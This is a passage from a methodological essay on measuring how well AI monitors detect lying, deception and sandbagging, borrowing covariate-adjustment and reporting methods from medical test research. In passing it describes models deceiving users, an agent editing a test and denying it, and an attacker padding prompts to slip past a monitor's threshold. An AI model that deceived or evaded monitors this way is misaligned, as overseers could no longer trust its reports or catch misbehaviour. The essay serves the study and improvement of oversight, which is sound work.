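In the matched data, the strong marker looks worse than the weak one, and each seems to add about 15 times as much to the covariate as it really does. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) reports the same kinds of error in simulations and in data on critically ill patients. Matching exaggerated the improvement from adding a marker by a factor of 2 to 10, and sometimes reversed the ranking of two markers. Fan and colleagues could correct the errors only with information about the risk factors in the whole population. A developer who matches on length should therefore record the lengths of the transcripts left out.

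We can't measure the effect of a covariate just by comparing matched and unmatched results. In *Clinical Comparator Dependence of Inflammatory and Hematologic Biomarker Discrimination for Sepsis*, the ratio of two types of white blood cell had an AUROC of 0.725 before matching and 0.636 after, when the controls were patients without suspected infection. Part of that fall probably occurred because the unmatched figure was inflated, but the matched figure may also be too low because the covariates still add noise. Only an adjusted analysis of the matched data would separate these two effects.

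### No comparable controls

Adjustment needs overlap: the test set must contain both cases and controls at each covariate value of interest. There is no overlap when the system prompt determines the label, as in von Klinski and colleagues' original persona data. A false answer given under a flat-earther prompt has no placement value, because no truthful answer came from the same prompt.

A regression on a numerical covariate will produce an adjusted figure even when the covariate's ranges for the two classes don't overlap. Suppose every honest reply has 100 to 300 words and every lie has 600 to 900. A line fitted to the honest replies predicts how a 700-word honest reply would score, but the test set has no honest replies near that length to check the prediction against. The AAUC then depends almost entirely on the assumption that the same line holds for longer replies.

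The prolactin study could easily have had the same problem, since all the healthy women gave blood at a clinic. Thorpe and colleagues could separate the effects of cancer and surgery only because 19 cancer patients gave blood at a clinic and 14 women with normal ovaries gave blood in surgery.

The same problem affects probe training. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree in conversations with an ally. He trained probes on those conversations for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that lied to rivals every time and one that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. On conversations with rivals, the probes had AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.815, respectively, for the true bit. The labels in the ally conversations give no reason to expect one result rather than the other.

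The best remedy is to collect the missing combination, as von Klinski and colleagues did by placing true and false answers under the same persona prompt. If the groups overlap only partly, analysts can keep only the range of covariate values that contains both. The sepsis researchers did this before matching, which in one analysis left 424 episodes of sepsis and 166 controls. The result applies only to that range, so analysts should state how many cases they dropped.

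### Thin strata and many topics

Even when the covariate distributions of cases and controls overlap, each stratum can contain too few transcripts to be useful. Janes and Pepe tested the stratified method on simulated data with a two-valued covariate. With 100 cases and 100 controls, the stratum that held most of the cases had about 30 controls. At an FPR of 5%, the estimated TPR was on average 6% too high in relative terms, and 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The intervals were accurate with 500 cases and 500 controls, and at an FPR of 50% they were accurate even with 100 of each.

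Adjusting for several covariates at once leaves far fewer controls in each stratum. Five length bands, ten topics, eight source models and four prompts make 1,600 strata. If 2,000 controls fall into them uniformly at random, only about 36% of the strata will contain the minimum of two controls that the software by Janes and colleagues requires. Almost two thirds of the cases would have no usable comparison.

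Topic is especially hard to adjust for because it has no natural list of values. Broad categories such as "cybersecurity" leave large differences within each stratum, while narrow ones leave hardly any controls in each. One option is to reduce many covariates to a single number, such as a propensity score, the predicted probability of being a case. To choose their controls, Thorpe and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate this score for each woman from her age, race, family history and collection date, then matched women with similar scores.

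A developer could train a classifier to predict the label from the user's request, then compare cases and controls with similar predictions. If the predictions are good estimates of the true probability, a monitor that responds only to the request will have an AUROC of about 0.5 in these comparisons. Requests with the same prediction can still concern different topics, which adds noise, so the result isn't quite the AAUC. The classifier's input should exclude the model's reply, because the reply may contain the misbehaviour, and adjusting for it would remove the signal.

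### Covariates that nobody recorded

No statistical method can adjust for a property missing from the data. If nobody had noted where each woman gave blood, prolactin would still have looked like an excellent test. Transcripts have many properties that can go unrecorded, such as the software around the model, the sampling settings or the person who wrote the prompts.

Thorpe and colleagues recommend using several control groups, since an unexpected difference between them can reveal a problem. For AI monitors, comparing one set of honest texts with another serves the same purpose. *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification* recommends a more thorough solution. Before anyone knows who has the disease, researchers collect specimens from a group of people like those who will take the test. They later pick cases and controls at random from that group, and the laboratory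 tests the specimens without knowing which are which.

A developer could similarly store transcripts and activations from ordinary use, label them afterwards and sample cases and controls from them. The two groups would then differ in length or topic only as they do in real traffic. But serious misbehaviour may be so rare that even a very large store would contain few cases, which is why researchers induce it.

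### Disputed labels

Covariate adjustment assumes the labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believes and wants.

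Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably producing a trained response without aiming to mislead Alice. Other cases may be role-play. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the President. It wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience.

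A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, this effect disappeared. They therefore think that Gemini had accepted the new identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. Liars' Bench labels similar claims as lies.

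In the part of Liars' Bench where a correct answer would supposedly help someone build a biological weapon, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. This looks more like a refusal constrained by the one-letter answer format than an attempt to fool the user. Other models may respond differently, so a label that suits one model can be wrong for another.

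Such errors reduce the AAUC as well as the pooled AUROC. Suppose a detector has a true AAUC of 0.95, all the honest labels are correct, and 40% of the supposed lies are role-play, which the detector rightly scores like other honest text. By the formula for labelling errors in the previous section, its measured AAUC would be 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.77. Adjusting for the prompt or length wouldn't recover the difference. A researcher can't simply adjust for role-play either, because whether the model is role-playing is the point in dispute.

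One response is to label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. The researcher then doesn't have to establish the model's motive, but must still establish what it believed. Cooney and colleagues tried three versions of their follow-up question, asking whether the model had lied, had been honest or had given a truthful answer. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the question about lying and 0.79 for the other two. This small difference doesn't show that the model treats lying and falsehood as the same, because the test set has only one label for both.

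Another response is to look for evidence of deception in the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did for their model organisms. Smith and colleagues accept this as sound for the models of 2025 but warn that it makes written-out deception a confounder. Every case then contains an explicit plan to deceive and no control does, so there is again no overlap between them. A detector could succeed by recognising the plan and still miss a model that deceives silently.

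The ten neutral answers in *Telling FIBS* are better evidence of the model's belief than a single answer would be, although a persuasive hint might still change that belief. In another of the paper's tests, a second model rated answers on politically censored subjects from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and the researchers kept only those rated above 90 or below 10. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, which can make a detector look more accurate than it would be on the full range.

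Smith and colleagues see some hope, especially in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. For example, a coding agent that edits a test and then denies it leaves a kind of evidence that a one-turn conversation can't provide.

### Adjusting the evaluation or retraining the monitor

An adjusted evaluation changes how a developer measures a monitor but doesn't change the monitor. Retraining produces a new monitor, which needs its own evaluation. For example, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added wrong-answer questions. Adjusting the test results could not have made the older probes as resistant to cues such as obedience, because it would not have changed their weights.

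Hollinsworth and colleagues used a lie detector while training models, and calculated its scores from the original model's activations instead of the newly trained model's. To check whether this had made their results look better than they were, they trained a separate probe on the new model's activations and recalculated the share of deception that went undetected. They concluded that using the original model's activations didn't explain their findings. This check is evidence about what a retrained probe can find in the new model, not about how the old probe would perform on it.

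A developer who judges a retrained monitor by its pooled AUROC may reject an improvement. Suppose retraining removes the effect of length from the invented monitor and changes nothing else. On the test set where 80% of cases and 20% of controls are long, its pooled AUROC falls from 0.825 to 0.638, while its AAUC stays at 0.638. On a set where half of each group is long, the same change raises the pooled AUROC from 0.596 to 0.638.

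## What adjusted reporting would change

Covariate adjustment is worth the extra work only if somebody would act differently on the result. Sometimes it barely changes the figures. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) scores answers to work out which version of a model wrote them, for example an owl-loving version or one with no prompt. The score is a sum over tokens, so it scales with length, and some versions write longer answers. Regressing length out of the score changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01, except in one comparison, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The paper still uses the raw score for its main results, on the grounds that length is a legitimate signal when the method has no advance information about which version writes more.

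The sandbagging detector that Lin and colleagues tested is at the other extreme, since its TPR fell from 89% to 2% when all the text came from one model. A reader can't tell from a pooled AUROC alone which of these situations applies, but six more lines of results would usually be enough to find out.

### A report for one monitor

Suppose a developer tests monitor A on chat transcripts and on transcripts of agents doing tasks with tools. The setting, chat or agent, is the covariate. Control scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both settings, and their mean is 0 in chat and 1 in agent tasks. Cases score 2.5 higher than controls in chat and 1.5 higher in agent tasks.

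| Line of the report | Monitor A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.940 | How well does the score rank this test set as a whole? |
| AUROC of the covariate alone | 0.750 | How well could a detector do if it knew only the setting? |
| AAUC | 0.887 | How well does the score rank cases above controls from the same setting? |
| AUROC in each setting | chat 0.961, agent 0.856 | Where does the monitor work best? |
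| TPR with an FPR of 1% in each setting | chat 57%, agent 20%, all cases 31% | How many cases would it catch if false alarms were equally common in both settings? |
| Share of transcripts from agents | cases 70%, controls 20% | Does the test set resemble the traffic the monitor will meet? |

The developer should publish the full ROC curve for each setting as well as its area, because an operator may need an FPR other than 1%.

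The covariate-alone line takes the least work to produce and can reveal a badly built test set before anyone trains a probe. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. The harmful requests all ended in a full stop and the ordinary ones usually didn't, so a detector using only the last character would have separated them almost perfectly. He stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before training his probes.

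A covariate may also be less accurate on new data. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives the AUROC of answer length alone for eight models on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. For all eight, length was less accurate on problems from other sources, and it transferred worst of the signals in the study. If a monitor's pooled AUROC is close to that of the covariate alone, an operator should ask whether the covariate will still predict misbehaviour in deployment.

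The last line lets operators reweight the TPRs for their own traffic, as they could for kinds of lie. If 20% of misbehaviour came from agents instead of 70%, monitor A's overall TPR at an FPR of 1% in each setting would be 50% instead of 31%.

### Choosing between two monitors

Adjusted figures can change which monitor a developer picks. Suppose monitor B's control scores don't depend on the setting, and its cases score 2.1 higher than controls in both settings.

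| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.940 | 0.931 |
| AAUC | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| TPR at an overall FPR of 1%, one threshold | 39% | 41% |
| TPR at an overall FPR of 1%, best threshold for each setting | 39% | 52% |

Pooled AUROC would lead the developer to choose monitor A. But monitor B catches slightly more cases with a single threshold, and many more if the operator sets a lower threshold for agent transcripts than for chat.

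Monitor A already gives agent transcripts higher scores, which helps on this test set because most of the cases come from agents. An operator can get the same advantage from monitor B by lowering the threshold for agents. With the best thresholds, both monitors have an FPR of about 4% for agents and 0.3% for chat, so monitor B detects more without raising more false alarms for any group of users. Even on the pooled view, where only total detections at a given overall FPR matter, monitor B should therefore be preferred. Choosing by AAUC rather than pooled AUROC gives the better monitor in this example.

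The pooled comparison also depends on where the controls come from. If more than about 29% of them came from agents, monitor B would have the higher pooled AUROC too, even though neither monitor had changed. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), which cites Janes and Pepe, is about this kind of reversal.

Adjustment is much less likely to change how two monitors rank if the covariate affects both in the same way. It matters most when a developer compares different types of monitor, such as a probe that averages over tokens and one that takes the maximum, because length affects them very differently.

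### Why AUROC is a poor guide at low false positive rates

The AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up one hundredth of that range, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1% can still have an AUROC of 0.99. Adjustment doesn't solve this problem because the AAUC is also an average over the whole range, so the report needs a separate line for the TPR at a low FPR.

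An ROC curve can be steep at low FPRs. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979, and of the 37 trajectories with a false claim, it caught 7 at an FPR of 1%, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. With only 37 such trajectories, the 95% interval for the TPR at an FPR of 1% runs from about 10% to 34%.

The TPR here is measured per trajectory but the FPR is measured per neutral turn, and trajectories in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. By the earlier calculation for repeated chances, the threshold that catches every case would raise a false alarm in about 56% of innocent 16-turn trajectories, and the 1% threshold in about 15%.

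Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of training probes for harmful requests on 12 small language models, and the AUROCs hid large differences between them:

| Training method | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that directly optimises the ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between the class means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle between activations and a learned direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |

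The top two methods differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in TPR. With the same method, TPRs differed by up to 34 points between models whose AUROCs were all above 0.96. A 9-billion-parameter safety classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught 30% of harmful requests at an FPR of 1%.

AUROC also understated the damage when Llorente-Saguer applied a probe trained on the base version of Gemma 3 to the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of a probe trained on the instruction-following version, a gap many readers would accept, but its TPR was 17.5% rather than 75.1%. Llorente-Saguer recommends that researchers publish low-FPR results by default.

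Reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't require probes to share a common scale, because a developer sets the threshold separately for each probe, from the scores of its own controls. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* follows the usual practice of using AUROC as the main measure, because accuracy requires a fixed threshold and no threshold is comparable between types of probe or between datasets. That is a good reason to avoid raw accuracy, but it doesn't apply to the TPR at a fixed FPR.

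### One threshold or several

An operator has to choose between a single threshold and the separate ones that the adjusted curve assumes. For monitor A, at an overall FPR of 1%, the two policies give these results:

| Policy | FPR, chat | FPR, agent | TPR, chat | TPR, agent | TPR, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.3% | 3.9% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Separate thresholds, equal FPR | 1% | 1% | 57% | 20% | 31% |

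With one threshold, people who use agents for harmless work face about 14 times as many false alarms per transcript as people who chat. They produce a fifth of the harmless traffic but receive 77% of the false alarms. In this example, the single threshold happens to equalise the TPR across the two groups. Separate thresholds equalise the FPR instead, but they miss four in five misbehaving agents. No choice of thresholds can equalise both rates at a 1% FPR, because the monitor is less accurate on agents.

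The single threshold catches more cases on this test set only because most of the cases come from agents. If misbehaviour were spread in proportion to traffic, with 20% of it from agents, the single threshold would catch 39% of cases and the separate thresholds would catch 50%. The two approaches would catch equally many if about 48% of misbehaviour came from agents. An operator who wants to maximise detections therefore has to estimate where misbehaviour will occur, and a test set of cases that researchers produced deliberately is weak evidence about that.

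False alarms can also do more harm in one setting than another. Interrupting an agent may waste hours of work, while blocking a chat message may delay its author by a few seconds. That would favour a stricter limit on false alarms for agents, but missing an agent's misbehaviour may also do more damage than missing a bad chat reply. Using the same FPR or the same threshold in both settings doesn't account for these differences in harm.

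Medical researchers have several rules for choosing thresholds. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) extends four of them to depend on covariates. It argues for this using Alzheimer's disease, where levels of some biomarkers in the fluid around the brain and spine differ between men and women, so the best threshold may differ too.

The oldest of the four rules, Youden's index, picks the threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR. It would be a bad choice for most AI monitors. For monitor A it would set the threshold halfway between the mean scores of cases and controls, giving an FPR of 11% in chat and 23% in agent tasks. A rule that starts from a target FPR is safer when nearly all the traffic is harmless. ROCnReg, the R package by Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, offers both rules.

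Separate thresholds also require the operator to know the covariate when the monitor scores a transcript. The operator usually knows the setting and the source model in advance, but can't know the length of a reply until the model has finished it, which is too late for a monitor meant to stop the reply partway through. To find the topic, the operator needs another classifier, whose mistakes will give some transcripts the wrong threshold.

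An attacker may be able to control the covariate. If long prompts have a higher threshold because harmless long prompts score higher, an attacker can pad a short attack to get the higher threshold. The attack can escape detection if the padding raises the threshold by more than it raises the score. Before adopting separate thresholds, a developer should pad some known attacks and count how many the monitor misses.

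### What medical reporting standards ask for

Medical journals already have a checklist for studies of test accuracy, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), which lists 30 items that every such study should report. Its starting point is the observation that a test's TPR and FPR vary between settings.

Several STARD items correspond closely to parts of the six-line report. STARD requires researchers to report the characteristics of the participants, the severity of disease among cases and the alternative diagnoses among controls, which together serve the same purpose as the covariate distributions. Researchers must also report any analyses of how accuracy varies, which would include the curves for each setting. They must explain how they chose the threshold and whether they did so in advance, and give a measure of precision for every estimate.

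STARD doesn't require studies to report the accuracy of the covariates alone or an adjusted figure. Bossuyt and colleagues mention that the incremental accuracy from combining tests can be more informative than the accuracy of one test, but the checklist doesn't include it. A study that follows the checklist gives readers enough information to suspect that a covariate has inflated a result, but they have to work out by how much themselves.

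*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer version of STARD for tests that use AI. It added or modified 18 items after a consultation with more than 240 people. Under its checklist, researchers should report the technical characteristics of the training, validation and test data, and whether the data represent the distribution of the disease in the intended population. If they use an outside dataset, they should explain how it differs from their own. Developers of AI monitors could adopt these items almost unchanged.

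Reviewers use QUADAS to judge the risk of bias in other researchers' published studies. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* includes questions about whether a study avoided a case-control design and fixed the threshold in advance. QUADAS-3 replaced that version in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now begin by defining the ideal trial for their question, then assess bias in the choice of participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis.

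Many test sets for lie detectors would do badly under these rules. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein* applied QUADAS-3 to 12 studies of a test for hospital-acquired brain infections. It rated six at high risk of bias, mainly because they had recruited cases and controls separately. As noted earlier, lie detector test sets often have the same design, which is a reason to publish the adjusted figures too.

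A checklist alone may not achieve much. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first STARD list appeared in 2003, studies included on average only 1.4 more of its items. In a later sample of 114 radiology articles, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% explained their sample size or gave a table of test results against true diagnoses. If AI developers published the scores, labels and covariates for every transcript, other people could calculate any missing results themselves.

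### What it costs in data

The earlier discussion of matching gave only the part of the AROC's variance that comes from estimating the thresholds. For the stratified method, Janes and Pepe derive the whole variance at an FPR of t as approximately

AROC(t) × (1 − AROC(t)) / n_case + t(1 − t) / n_control × sum over z of p_case(z)² × r(z)² / p_control(z)

where n_case and n_control are the numbers of cases and controls, and r(z) is again the slope of the covariate-specific curve at t. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary variance of a proportion, and would remain even if the thresholds were known exactly. The rest comes from estimating them.

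At low FPRs, the thresholds are the larger source of error. In Janes and Pepe's main simulation, which had equal numbers of cases and controls, the controls contributed about four times as much variance as the cases at an FPR of 5%, but only 1.25 times as much at 50%. For monitor A at an FPR of 1%, the controls would contribute 14 times as much.

The formula shows which transcripts to collect. These are approximate 95% margins of error for monitor A's adjusted TPR of 31%:

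| Cases | Chat controls | Agent controls | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | 400 | ±10 points |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | ±8 points |
| 200 | 16,000 | 4,000 | ±7 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | 2,400 | ±7 points |

Increasing the number of controls tenfold helps more than increasing the number of cases tenfold, and adding 2,000 agent controls helps almost as much as adding 18,000 controls of both kinds. With 400 agent controls, only four lie above the 1% threshold, so the threshold's position is very uncertain. The developer can add agent controls alone without changing what the AROC measures.

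A developer may also want to check that a threshold really has the intended FPR in each stratum. To measure an FPR of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520

independent controls per stratum. Eight source models would need about 12,000 controls, and thin strata would soon make the requirement impossible to meet for combinations of several covariates. For an FPR of 0.1%, the target in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a margin of 0.05 points requires about 15,000 controls per stratum. A developer who can't collect that many should report a higher FPR, such as 5%, alongside the uncertain result at 1%, or use a regression that shares information between strata.

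### Transcripts that aren't independent

These sample sizes assume that each control provides new information. If a developer samples ten replies to every prompt, the replies will tend to get similar scores. With m replies per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between replies to the same prompt, the design effect is 3.7, so 1,520 controls from 152 prompts would give about as much information as 410 independent ones. Adding prompts would help much more than adding replies to the same prompts.

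The bootstrap can allow for this. The analyst draws prompts, rather than individual transcripts, at random with replacement, keeps all the transcripts from each one, and repeats the whole calculation several hundred times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Janes and Pepe recommend the bootstrap partly because it can handle clustered data, and in their simulations it was more reliable than estimating the variance formula directly.

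When cases and controls share a scenario, the bootstrap should resample them together. For example, the AI Liar data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* consist of 54 transcripts, one honest and one deceptive from each of 27 scenarios. Each bootstrap sample should draw 27 scenarios with replacement and keep both transcripts from each. The same paper's role-playing set has 371 scenarios, which should give a much more dependable confidence interval.

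Each bootstrap round must also re-estimate the adjustment. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* does this by refitting its regression on length in every bootstrap sample. Estimating the thresholds once and keeping them fixed would leave the variance from the controls out of the interval, and that is most of the variance at low FPRs.

### Software

ROCnReg calculates the pooled, covariate-specific and covariate-adjusted curves, along with the AAUC and the thresholds for a target FPR. It can also calculate a partial area, which covers only FPRs up to a chosen limit and so avoids most of the AUROC's weakness there. The rocreg command in Stata, a commercial statistics program, fits ROC regressions and adjusts for covariates.

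For a covariate with a few values, such as the source model, a developer needs neither package, because the stratified AAUC takes a few lines of code in any language. The developer can test the code by entering the covariate itself as the monitor's score. Every case then ties with every control in its stratum, so the AAUC must be exactly 0.5.
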